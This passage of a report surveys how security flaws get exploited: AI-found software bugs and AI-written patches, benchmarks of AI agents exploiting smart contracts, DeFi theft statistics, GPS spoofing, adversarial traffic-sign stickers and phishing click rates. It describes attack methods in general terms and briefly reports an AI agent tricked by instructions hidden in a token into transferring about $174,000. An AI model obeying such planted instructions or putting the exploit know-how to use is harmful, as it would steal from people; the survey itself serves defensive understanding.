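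The ratio of newly exploited flaws to published flaws fell because publications grew by 45% in six months while newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. About 200 of the newly published flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days, much as in the two previous years. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws that Garrity tracked, or 1.3%, which is not an unusual rate. More of these flaws may still be exploited, because many attacks come months or years after publication.

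A low exploitation rate could mean that most flaws are useless to attackers, or that attackers have more usable flaws than they need and pick the easiest. If attackers exploit few flaws because exploits take a lot of work to write, AI that reduces this work could raise the rate quickly. The steady number of early attacks is mild evidence that the rate had not risen this way by mid-2026.

Other defences can stop an attacker from exploiting an unpatched flaw. A firewall may block the malicious request, the vulnerable feature may be switched off, or the machine may sit on a separate network that the attacker can't reach. Qualys argues that after allowing for such protections, only a fraction of even the highest-priority flaws are exploitable in a given organisation. That is plausible, but Qualys doesn't say how large the fraction is, and it sells a tool for identifying the exploitable flaws.

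Repairs are getting faster in some respects. The average time from detecting a CISA-listed flaw to closing it fell from 79.5 days in 2022 to 23.6 in 2025. The drop overstates the progress because the average excludes flaws that remain open. Organisations also fixed 63.7 million cases in 2025 before CISA had listed the flaw, 30% more than in 2024. CISA now recommends patching the riskiest flaws within as little as three days, which would be a large change from 68% still being open after seven days.

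Some delay is sensible, because updates can themselves be dangerous. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use outside software libraries within a day of their release. This exposes them to attacks like the recent ones in which criminals slipped malicious code into new versions. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the tampering, but it also leaves any flaw the release fixes open for longer.

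### Patches written by AI

AI could shorten the initial wait for a fix by writing fixes as quickly as it finds flaws. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested AI-written fixes for six serious open-source flaws, including ones in Linux and Chrome. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts per flaw, with instructions of varying accuracy. The results exclude 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had looked for the official fix.

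Of the remaining patches, 26% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or did both. Accurate guidance raised the share of clean fixes to 31%, while wrong information about the cause or the fix lowered it to 15%. The researchers had expected more than 67%.

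More than a third of the patches that did work were fragile. In one program, the models often disabled certain characters in the user's input so that a malicious command wouldn't run. The proper fix was to replace the component that ran commands with a restricted one. The models' patches blocked the attack they had seen, but different input might get past them.

Each attempt cost $2 to $3, or roughly $8 to $11 per clean patch at a 26% success rate. That excludes checking which patches are clean, which is probably most of the expense, as it is with AI bug reports. A mistaken patch can make matters worse, because the maintainers may announce the flaw and consider it fixed while attackers can still exploit it.

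The test was hard because every flaw needed changes in several places and some of the instructions were deliberately wrong. 1Password later acknowledged that its settings and cost limits might have held the models back. The researchers used only flaws that had been disclosed recently. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that older tests inflate AI's success rate because models may have seen the official fixes in their training data.

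Simple flaws are presumably easier to patch, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since the study, so the 26% figure is a poor forecast for 2027. It still supports testing patches by running attacks against them, as Anthropic recommended in response, with an expert making the final check. Even a perfect patch doesn't protect a server until it is installed there.

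## Smart contracts: public code that holds money

Some programs cannot be patched. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together) that holds and moves money by its own rules. Decentralised finance, or DeFi, consists of exchanges, lenders and other financial services built from these contracts. A smart contract pays out whenever its code allows, with no bank clerk to question a strange withdrawal, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), smart contracts protect more than $100 billion.

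### Rehearsing on a copy

Smart contracts give an attacker most of the advantages of a physics simulator. The software that runs contracts on Ethereum and similar blockchains processes one transaction at a time, and every computer in the network calculates the same result from the same starting point. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) explains that anyone can copy the current state of a blockchain to a private machine. An attack that works on the copy should work on the real contract, unless somebody changes the relevant balances first.

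A transaction is also atomic, so either all of its steps take effect or none do. An attacker can therefore write an attack that cancels itself if it wouldn't make a profit, and lose only the transaction fee. Atomicity also makes *flash loans* possible. A contract can lend a stranger millions of dollars without collateral, because the loan is undone if the borrower doesn't repay it before the transaction ends. Attackers can use flash loans to carry out attacks that require more money than they have.

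The code is also easy to find. Of the 541 thefts in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 79% involved contracts with published source code. Developers publish it so that users can check what they are trusting with their money. Only 153 of the 541 contracts (28%) used a design that lets developers replace the code later, in which a permanent contract passes requests to a replaceable one. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* that contract owners are often anonymous, so someone who finds a flaw may have nobody to tell.

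The resemblance ends when the attacker moves from the copy to the real blockchain, where theft is a crime, the ledger permanently records each step, and a drained contract has nothing left to steal.

### A theft by distorted price

*EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real theft that depended on how a trading pool sets prices. Such a pool is a contract that holds two assets and lets people swap one for the other. In a common design, the product of the two amounts must stay the same during a swap.

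As an invented example, suppose a pool holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, so a token costs about $100. Somebody who sells 100 tokens to the pool receives about $9,100. Now suppose instead that the pool first loses 900 tokens without payment, leaving 100 tokens and $100,000. The next person to sell 100 tokens doubles the number of tokens in the pool, so the dollars must halve, and the seller receives $50,000.

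In the real case, the token's code removed the tokens from the pool. It charged a fee on transfers but left most of the fee in the sender's account until someone triggered a payout. When the sender was a trading pool, the pool's price was therefore based partly on tokens it would lose at the payout. The thief used borrowed money to build up unpaid fees in the pool, triggered the payout and profited from the distorted price.

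Liang and colleagues gave this token's code to OpenAI's GPT-5 in five runs. The model found the flaw every time but never produced a working exploit. When they also gave it structured notes on how DeFi services work and how earlier attacks had exploited them, it succeeded in four runs out of five. The model seems to have lacked knowledge of how contracts affect one another, which is easy to write down and reuse.

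### Tests on contracts with known flaws

The best-known test of AI on smart contracts is SCONE-bench, which Xiao, Killian and colleagues built in a 2025 research project with Anthropic. It contains 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025, excluding thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people. For each contract, the researchers gave an AI agent the source code, a private copy of the blockchain from the time of the theft, a million units of the local currency and an hour to make a profit.

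Between them, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts (51%), for $550 million in simulated money. The models might have read about some of these thefts during training, so the researchers also looked at the 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models between them exploited 19 of these, for $4.6 million, 92% of which came from two contracts.

These results measure the models' skill. They don't show how common flaws are, because the researchers chose only contracts that somebody had already robbed, so every one had a flaw. Models have since become more skilled. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in a newer version of the test, for $35 million.

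EVMbench, which OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm, tests AI agents on 117 flaws that people found in 40 security audits. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% at exploiting them, compared with 33% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Agents were worse at finding flaws than at exploiting them, partly because they sometimes stopped after the first one. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that four of the flaws rated high in severity were not exploitable. OpenAI warns that heavily used contracts get much more scrutiny than those in its test and may be harder to exploit.

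Peng and colleagues got a far worse result on 22 thefts that happened after mid-February 2026. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but the five agents they tested on exploitation failed in all 110 attempts. Yet on SCONE-bench, Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model, had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts. SCONE-bench gave agents plenty of starting money and counted a success if any of eight tries worked, while Peng and colleagues made agents gather the blockchain data and the tokens for the attack themselves. These differences probably explain much of the gap, which is a reason not to read either score as a thief's chance of success.

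CyberChainBench tests both attack and repair, and its best agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 43.7% on exploitation and 23.4% on patching. These percentages measure different things, so they don't show that AI is almost twice as good at attacking as at defending. The exploitation score is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent took in 200 cases, after the researchers told it which function was flawed. The patching score is the share of 94 repairable contracts for which the agent's patch stopped the theft and still let all the legitimate transactions through.

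GPT-5.5's patches stopped the theft in 47.9% of cases, but about half of those patches also broke something that honest users needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 98.9% of the thefts, but its patches preserved normal use in only 1.1% of cases. A defender's job is harder than a thief's in this respect, because only the defender has to keep the contract working.

### Two flaws in 2,849 contracts

In October 2025, Xiao and colleagues also had two agents, running GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, again on a private copy. Each agent found two new flaws that it could exploit for profit, apparently the same two, which gives a density of about one flaw per 1,425 contracts.

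The two exploits were worth $3,694 in simulated revenue, and running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The search therefore found about 0.6 flaws per $1,000 spent and returned $1.06 for each dollar. The $218 profit is before wages and transaction fees, and doesn't account for the risk of prosecution.

With only two finds, chance alone makes the rate very uncertain. A 95% confidence interval runs from about one contract in 12,000 to one in 400. The way the researchers chose the contracts matters as well:

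| Filter | Contracts left |
|---|---|
| Deployed on Binance Smart Chain from April to September 2025 | 9,437,874 |
| Follows the standard format for a token | 73,542 |
| Somebody traded the token in September | 39,000 |
| Developer published and verified the source code | 23,500 |
| At least $1,000 available for trading on exchanges | 2,849 |

The sample is 0.03% of the original list, and applying its rate to the other 9.4 million contracts would be a mistake because most of them aren't tokens and many probably hold nothing worth taking. The sample is also weak evidence about large lenders and exchanges, which have more complicated code but usually pay for audits.

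The last filter excludes tokens whose trading pools thieves had already emptied. A token robbed in June, for example, would no longer have had $1,000 available in October. The researchers' rate therefore covers only flaws left after other people had searched. It also leaves out flaws that the agents missed in their single attempt at each contract, and flaws that would let somebody freeze or destroy money without gaining any. The agreement between the two agents is weak evidence that they found everything, since AI models tend to miss the same flaws.

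The return of $1.06 per dollar spent is even less stable than the rate. One of the flaws was in a function meant only to estimate a holder's rewards, but it credited the caller with new tokens each time it was called. This flaw was worth about $2,500 in October but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available. At the June value, the whole search would have found the same number of flaws but returned almost $6 per dollar spent.

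Other people soon found both flaws. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money at risk from the reward function, an anonymous *white hat* (a hacker who acts for the owners' benefit) recovered it and returned it to the owners. The other flaw let anyone collect certain trading fees. The researchers couldn't find a way to contact the contract's developer, and a thief took about $1,000 four days after the agent discovered the flaw. These are only two cases, but they suggest that many people already compete to find such flaws, even for small sums.

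Later models should find more flaws. Xiao and colleagues reported that the computation needed for a successful exploit had fallen by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. The cost of a whole search may not have fallen by the same amount, because most of the $3,476 was spent on contracts where the agent found nothing, and the saving there depends on how soon a model stops searching a contract where it won't find a flaw. For 2026, Liang and colleagues report that their system found 21 new flaws in live projects, and that developers acknowledged or patched 16 of them. This result can't replace the figure of one in 1,425 without the number of contracts searched.

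### Losses as a share of the money held

Thefts provide another check, since they cover the large contracts that the October search left out. The table compares losses with a round $100 billion held in DeFi. The true total changes with cryptocurrency prices, so the shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The losses for 2024 and 2025 come from Digital Money Box's *Crypto Hacks Swipe Nearly $3 Billion In 2025 Despite Fewer Attacks*, and the 2026 total is Quill Audits' count, quoted in The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). The figure for code flaws alone comes from CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) and includes some thefts outside DeFi.

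| Period | Losses counted | Amount | Share of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | DeFi, all causes | $1,029 million | 1.0% |
| 2025 | DeFi, all causes | $649 million | 0.6% |
| First half of 2026 | DeFi, all causes | $935 million | 0.9% |
| First half of 2026 | Code flaws only | $152 million | 0.15% |

At the 2026 rate, code flaws would cost about 0.3% of the money held in smart contracts each year. Some published estimates are much higher. Liang and colleagues cite $3.6 billion in losses to smart-contract flaws in 2025. That is more than the $3.4 billion that thieves took from the entire cryptocurrency industry that year, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, so it probably includes thefts made with stolen keys.

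A thief who has an account's private key, the secret number that authorises payments from it, doesn't need a flaw in the code. CertiK counted 204 thefts through code flaws in the first half of 2026, averaging about $740,000 each, and 33 through compromised wallets, averaging $13.5 million. Trail of Bits, a security company, attributed 43.8% of crypto hacks in 2024 to stolen keys.

The shift towards keys and infrastructure appears large in Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026). Losses to code flaws fell from $263 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $88 million a year later, while losses to compromised keys and infrastructure rose from $291 million to $675 million. In the 2026 quarter, code flaws caused 44 of the 67 thefts but about 11% of the losses.

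That 11% depends heavily on how Hacken classified one theft. KelpDAO, a service that moved tokens between blockchains, released them whenever a single outside verifier approved. Attackers compromised the verifier and took $292 million. Hacken counts this as an infrastructure failure, but relying on one verifier was also a design flaw. If Hacken had counted the loss as a design flaw in the contracts, the contracts' share would rise to about 50%. The claim that code flaws cause many small thefts is therefore safer than the claim that they cause a small part of the damage.

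### Suspected AI-assisted thefts

There is little evidence that thieves used AI in particular cases. Hacken found no theft in the second quarter of 2026 that investigators had confirmed as AI-enabled, and called the link between new models and the number of thefts speculation. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) labels a $4.7 million theft as AI-assisted. But this is an AI-written entry in an incident database, and it bases the label on an article that linked the theft to AI's growing ability to analyse old code, not on evidence of what the thief did.

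In DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*, a security officer at the company Halborn calls the $26 million theft from Truebit a likely candidate for an AI-assisted attack. The thief exploited a flaw in how an old contract calculated prices, in code that had been public for more than five years. According to Huang, Ji and colleagues, Halborn also reported signs that a language model had helped in the theft of over $120 million from the exchange Balancer in November 2025. That theft exploited the direction in which the code rounded numbers, a mistake about as small as those that simulated robots exploit.

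DL News also quotes a Hacken researcher who saw identical attack attempts on many contracts at once. This suggests automation, but ordinary scripts could also make such attempts. Thieves have little reason to explain their methods, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that they aren't using AI. In the quarter's one well-documented case involving AI, an AI agent was the target. Somebody hid instructions in a digital token and got the agent to transfer about $174,000, then returned the money.

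### What survival proves

A contract that holds a large sum attracts thieves from around the world. Aave, the largest DeFi lender, held about $26 billion in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *A $285 Million Crypto Hack and Falling Rates Rock DeFi World* (2026). If its main contracts had a flaw that was easy to find, someone would probably have exploited it by now.

This kind of survival filters out some flaws much more than others. Suppose 1,000 contracts go live, of which 100 have a flaw that human attackers find with a 50% chance each year, and 20 have a flaw that no human would find. After five years, about 97 of the 100 have been robbed and three survive, as do all 20 of the others. Only about 2.5% of the surviving contracts are flawed, compared with 12% at the start, so age is good evidence of safety. But human attackers can't find 20 of the 23 remaining flaws, and a better AI model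 might find them all in one week.

The real data are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. CertiK reports that a growing share of thefts that exploit code involve contracts more than a year old. AI search could be the cause, but so could the number of old contracts, which grows every year. Xiao and colleagues studied 48 thefts and found almost no relation between a contract's age and the amount stolen. Their sample contains only robbed contracts, so it can't show whether old contracts are less likely to be robbed.

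Some old contracts survived because neither attackers nor defenders were examining them. According to Hacken, when a project moves to a new version, its old contracts disappear from its website but still run on the blockchain, sometimes with users' money in them, and audits and monitoring no longer cover them. In one quarter, thieves took $4 million from old contracts belonging to the project Aztec and $2.1 million from those of Thetanuts.

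Many flawed contracts are safe only because they hold nothing worth stealing. *All Your Tokens are Belong to Us* (2024) examined one type of flaw and found it in 348 contracts. Thieves had exploited three of them, and 47 were at risk. Many of the rest had been active only briefly.

### Bounties, pauses and rescues

Many projects pay *bounties* to people who report flaws privately. In the first half of 2026, the bounty platform Immunefi paid about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs, or about $16,000 each, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). The median thief in CyberChainBench made $49,000, and a few enormous thefts raised the average to $2.1 million. Liang and colleagues earned only $2,900 for flaws in projects holding $70.6 million. Collecting a bounty is legal, but the bounty for a flaw in a large contract may be a small fraction of what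 a thief could take.

Defenders sometimes get a warning before a theft, because an attacker often has to place their own contract on the blockchain first, where anyone can read it. *SoK* (2022), a survey of DeFi attacks, found that in 103 attacks (56%), some time passed between this step and the first harmful transaction. The average gap was about an hour for attacks on the DeFi services themselves. ForkLog reports that monitoring picked up suspicious activity at Venus Protocol 18 hours before an attack in September 2025. An attacker who does everything in one transaction gives no such warning.

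When the code can't be changed, white hats may rescue the money by using the flaw before a thief does. zkSecurity, another security company, describes a 2026 case in which white hats saved about $1.5 million this way. Stolen money can sometimes be recovered too, but CertiK counted $115 million frozen or returned in the first half of 2026, less than 9% of the losses.

Developers can also make a contract harder for AI to search. Huang, Ji and colleagues tested a method that spreads a contract's code over several blockchain addresses while keeping the source public. In tests on 387 contracts with known flaws, AI agents identified the cause in 23.5% of contracts without the method and 6.6% with it. The flaws remained, and the method would also make more work for independent researchers who wanted to report them.

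Emergency pauses and replaceable code let developers respond faster, but somebody has to hold the key that controls them. Wasabi Protocol lost $5 million in 2026 when an attacker used a compromised administrator's key to install a malicious upgrade. Hacken recommends a compulsory delay between approving such a change and executing it, which gives the team time to cancel it. Drift Protocol had no delay on its shared administrative account, and attackers who had tricked its team into signing approvals in advance took $285 million in about twelve minutes. But the same delay also holds up a genuine fix while thieves are using the flaw, unless developers make an exception for emergencies.

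## Sensors in cars, ships and aircraft: how easily they are fooled

A ship's navigation software can work as its programmers intended and still steer the ship the wrong way if the incoming signals are false. A sensor measures something simple, such as the arrival time of a radio wave or a pattern of light, and software infers a fact from it, such as the ship's position or the presence of a stop sign. Many signals carry no proof of where they came from, so anyone who can produce the right measurement can make the software infer something false. *Spoofing* means feeding a sensor a false signal that passes as real, while *jamming* only drowns out the real signal.

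Satellite navigation is the most important example. The satellites of GPS, the American system, broadcast the time and their own positions, and a receiver uses each signal's delay to calculate its distance from the satellite. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a false signal that changes the apparent delay by one microsecond changes the calculated distance by 300 metres. Bhatti and Humphreys explain in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that military GPS signals are unpredictable by design, which makes them hard to imitate. Civil signals are unencrypted and unauthenticated, and public documents describe their format.

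The density of flaws again depends on whether we count affected receivers or distinct flaws. Almost every civil receiver has this weakness, but it is the same one in each. Because the specification is public, an attacker needs no effort to find the weakness, only to exploit it.

### A yacht off course

In June 2013 a University of Texas team, aboard by invitation, used false navigation signals to divert a 65-metre yacht, the White Rose of Drachs, in international waters off Italy. UT Austin News' *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (2013) describes how the researchers broadcast the signals until they controlled the position that the yacht's receivers reported. No alarm went off. When the display showed the yacht slightly off course, the crew corrected it, and each correction took the yacht further from its intended route. Humphreys, who led the team, said everyone could feel the ship turn while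 the chart showed a straight line. The yacht ended up on a parallel track hundreds of metres away.

The conditions were favorable, since the researchers could stay on the target ship's deck for as long as they liked. Bhatti and Humphreys also wrote that nobody had yet confirmed a malicious attack of this kind. The demonstration showed that spoofing a ship was possible, but not that it was a common danger.

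### Interference with aircraft

Interference is now routine in some regions. According to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports of jamming rose by 67% and reports of spoofing by 193% between 2023 and 2025. Part of the increase may be because crews have learned to recognise interference. The percentages don't show which is more common, because spoofing could nearly triple and still be rarer than jamming.

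IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) has a more consistent measure, based on data that aircraft record automatically. GPS signal losses rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The provisional figure for 2025 is 57.1. Jamming causes such losses, but solar storms and reflected signals can too. Spoofing may not show up in this measure, because a spoofed receiver still reports a position. IATA is developing a separate measure for spoofing.

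Other counts are even harder to compare. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites two figures that can't be measuring the same thing: 36,253 interference events that the UN's aviation agency recorded over 21 months, and a separate estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month.

IATA worries more about spoofing than jamming because crews take longer to notice it. A false position can trigger a pull-up warning when there is no mountain ahead, or prevent the warning when there is one. The effects can also outlast the false signal. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, receivers exposed to interference often needed more than 30 minutes to recover, long enough for an airliner to fly some 400 km.

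Losing the GPS signal very rarely leads to an accident. Airlines had 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, from all causes. At IATA's recorded rate, a million flights would lose the GPS signal about 57,000 times. Even if interference had caused every accident, there would have been about 43,000 signal losses for each one.

IATA reasonably credits aircraft backup systems with helping crews cope with interference. However, it also identifies militaries as the main source of deliberate interference, and they are presumably not trying to crash the airliners that fly through it. The record shows that crews cope well with interference aimed at somebody else, but it is much weaker evidence that they would cope with an attacker targeting a particular flight.

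### Interference with ships

At sea, the worst recent interference followed the outbreak of war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents in the first eight days, affecting 2,694 vessels around the Gulf. For March 7, it counted 559 affected vessels, while India Shipping News' *GPS Jamming rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf* cites a count of more than 1,650 from the tracking company Windward. The threefold difference suggests that the two companies defined an affected vessel differently.

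Windward's data placed ships on dry land in several countries. This interference looks more like spoofing than jamming, the term both reports use, because a jammed receiver normally gives no position at all. JMIC (2026), a maritime information centre that advises shipping in the region, named both jamming and spoofing in a mid-March advisory.

By August, interference had fallen below its March peak, according to the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, a British office that collects reports from merchant ships. UKMTO considered physical attacks the greater concern, with 16 projectile strikes in a month. On November 12, JMIC (2026) reported that interference had increased again in the Arabian Gulf. A few days later, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that up to 1,000 ships a day were being targeted and that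 shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation.

### Traffic signs, in the laboratory and on cars

Researchers can also fool camera systems with stickers that make a neural network miss a traffic sign, or posters that make it detect one that isn't there. Laser sensors measure distance by timing the reflections of their own pulses, so a false pulse that arrives at the right moment can look like an object. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on cameras, laser sensors and radar in the laboratory, but have rarely tested them on cars that people can buy. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions.

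Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, and got a much less alarming result. They tried three published methods for hiding signs on four recent car models from popular brands. They had to rebuild the methods because none of the original teams had released their code. The carmakers' networks are secret, so for each method they made one set of stickers with each of two public neural networks. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and stickers.

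Only two of the 30 (6.7%) worked. The average success rate in the original papers was 51.6% for attacks on networks other than those used to design the stickers. The method with the best published result, 89.8%, failed in every combination.

The 6.7% is an average over 30 combinations, so it describes an attacker who picks a car and a set of stickers at random. Both successes were against the same car model's recognition of stop signs. Attackers therefore fooled one car model in four, and anyone who tried all six sets of stickers on that model's stop-sign system would have found two that worked in all three runs. The original 51.6% was also scored differently, on single camera images instead of on what the car finally displayed to its driver.

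This difference in scoring is connected to Wang and colleagues' main explanation, which is what they call spatial memorisation. Once a car with this feature had detected a sign, it stored the sign's type and location until it had driven past. Three of the four models did this. In one test, the researchers showed a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, and these cars still had it stored.

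To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are *m* such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability *x*, independently of the others, the chances are:

- hiding a real sign: *x*<sup>*m*</sup>
- creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − *x*)<sup>*m*</sup>

With a 50% chance at each moment, the two attacks quickly diverge:

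| Moments when the car could detect the sign | Chance of hiding a real sign | Chance of creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

The independence assumption exaggerates the gap, because stickers that work at 20 metres will often work at 15 metres too. But measured success rates vary with distance, and a low rate over one range of distances can make an attack fail. One of the three methods fooled a known network in 57% of images on average, but in only 10% of those taken from five to ten metres away. Wang and colleagues calculated that the method would hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory only 6.6% of the time.

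Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the only model that any of the six sets of stickers fooled had memory, and the one model without it resisted them all. Stickers designed for a public network often don't work on a carmaker's private one, and this simpler reason probably matters at least as much.

The tests may also have made the cars look safer than they are. The researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park for safety. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign at that speed but less than four at 30 mph, so a car with a memory had about six times as long to detect the sign as it would on a normal road. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in about a third of such tests.

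The tests on cars covered only hiding signs, which is harder than creating false ones if the car remembers signs it has already detected. For one method that can do both, Wang and colleagues calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for creating a false one, on networks that the attacker hadn't used to design the method. These rates come from tests on research networks, not cars, but they are a good reason not to conclude that commercial sign recognition is generally hard to fool. The study didn't measure how well attacks on laser sensors carry over to commercial vehicles.

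### What a second sensor adds

A car or ship can compare one sensor with another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a car's camera works one time in ten and so does an attack on its laser sensor. If the car acts only when both agree, the attacker has to fool both:

P(both fooled) = P(camera fooled) × P(laser fooled, given that the camera is)

The result depends heavily on the last term:

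| Chance of fooling the laser sensor once the camera is fooled | Chance of fooling both | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 100 |
| 50% (partly linked) | 5% | 20 |
| 100% (fully linked) | 10% | 10 |

Independent sensors make the attacker's job ten times harder, but this benefit disappears if the sensors are fully linked. Two GPS receivers on the same ship are close to fully linked, because both receive the same false signal. Ships carry the second receiver in case the main one breaks. Bhatti and Humphreys point out that such backups fail against a deliberate attacker because "fraud is different from faults".

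The rule for combining sensors also matters. If a car brakes whenever either of two sensors detects an obstacle, an attacker who wants to make it brake for nothing needs to fool only one. With a 10% chance of fooling each sensor, the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, nearly double the chance with a single sensor. This rule makes it harder to hide a real obstacle but easier to create a false one. The memory in Wang and colleagues' cars had the same effect with signs.

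Even a fully independent sensor helps only if it is precise enough to reveal a false reading. A crew can estimate the ship's position by dead reckoning, using its compass and its speed through the water, but this ignores ocean currents. If a current of half a metre per second is plausible, a discrepancy of 1.8 km after an hour could be natural. Bhatti and Humphreys found that even the best combination of compass, speed log and a model of the ship's movement would not reliably detect a subtle attack before the position error became hazardous.

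They thought comparing radar images with charts would help much more, at least near land. But coastlines shift with the tide and charts are imprecise, so many crews don't trust the comparison. Crews can also compare where radar detects other ships with the positions those ships broadcast. Those positions usually come from satellite navigation too, so a false signal that covers the whole area can corrupt both the ship's own position and the ones it is checked against.

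*Inertial navigation* tracks a vehicle's movement by adding up its measured accelerations and rotations. It uses no outside signals, so a false radio signal can't affect it directly. But small measurement errors also add up, and the calculated position gradually drifts. Many systems correct this drift with satellite navigation, so a spoofed position can still affect them unless the software checks it first. IATA recommends that pilots check their position against ground-based radio beacons, what they can see, and air traffic control.

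Crews don't always notice when their instruments are wrong. In 1995 the antenna cable of the cruise ship Royal Majesty came loose, and its GPS unit switched to dead reckoning without the crew noticing. The ship drifted 31 km off course and ran aground near Nantucket, after the crew had misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. There was no attacker, but the instruments had been so reliable that nobody doubted them. The yacht's crew in 2013 made a similar mistake. Crews who cross the Gulf today expect their instruments to be wrong, which probably makes them much harder to fool.

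### Signed signals and old receivers

The most direct fix is to let receivers verify a signal's origin. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers an authentication service that adds a cryptographic code to the data from its satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the key for checking the code only afterwards, so a forger can't compute a valid code in time. This protects the content of the message, but it is less effective against someone who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay. The codes in the delayed signals are still valid, so receivers also need other checks.

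They also need to support the service, and most ships and aircraft won't for a long time. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Humphreys says that many ships use only the original civil GPS signal, and that no aircraft flying today has a built-in receiver that can use any other. He calls this "out of date by 15 years". As with unsupported routers, the owner often has to replace the device, which on an aircraft is far more work than installing an update.

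Defenders are still at an early stage in other ways. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-phase plan that relies on logging when and where interference affects the company's aircraft. *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office, found that the aviation regulator had not finished assessing the risks of spoofing and jamming, and could not monitor all such threats in real time. It also reports that the text messages controllers and pilots exchange lack proof of origin. A forged message could, for example, cancel a flight's clearance.

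Sensor flaws are as well known as any in computer security, and they remain unfixed longer than most. They are still much harder to exploit than the physics errors that simulated robots find over millions of attempts. Someone has to put a transmitter within range or a sticker on a particular sign, and the sticker affects only the cars that pass it. An AI agent that can act only over the internet would need a person or a machine in the right place. An attacker can buy the same car or receiver and rehearse in private, but the real attempt takes place in public, in whatever light, weather and traffic there is at the time.

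Other people can also notice the interference. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reported that in March 2026 ship-tracking maps showed vessels apparently sailing towards the Strait of Hormuz in long straight lines that no real traffic follows. Investigators can trace the signal from a transmitter that interferes with navigation, and IATA lists efforts to locate such transmitters among the defences. The risk of being traced should deter a thief or a smuggler more than a government at war. Ships in the Gulf were still reporting interference in November, eight months after it was visible on the maps.

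## People: how often deception works

An attacker can deceive a ship's crew by feeding its instruments a false GPS signal or by sending the crew an email. *Social engineering* means getting a person with legitimate access to act for the attacker, for example by making a payment or typing a password into a fake website. *Phishing* is social engineering through deceptive messages, and *spear phishing* tailors each message to its recipient.

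For a typical email attack to succeed, the message must get through the filters, the recipient must open it, follow the link and enter a password, and the password must let the attacker in. Most studies count only the people who follow the link, because that is easy to record. A click alone can occasionally infect a computer, but the attacker usually needs the later steps too, so the click rate is normally much higher than the rate of successful break-ins.

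### Clicks at a health system

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The health system used ten different emails and set its filters to let them through. The results for six of them show how much depends on the lure:

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Clicked the link |
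|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Enrolment in benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

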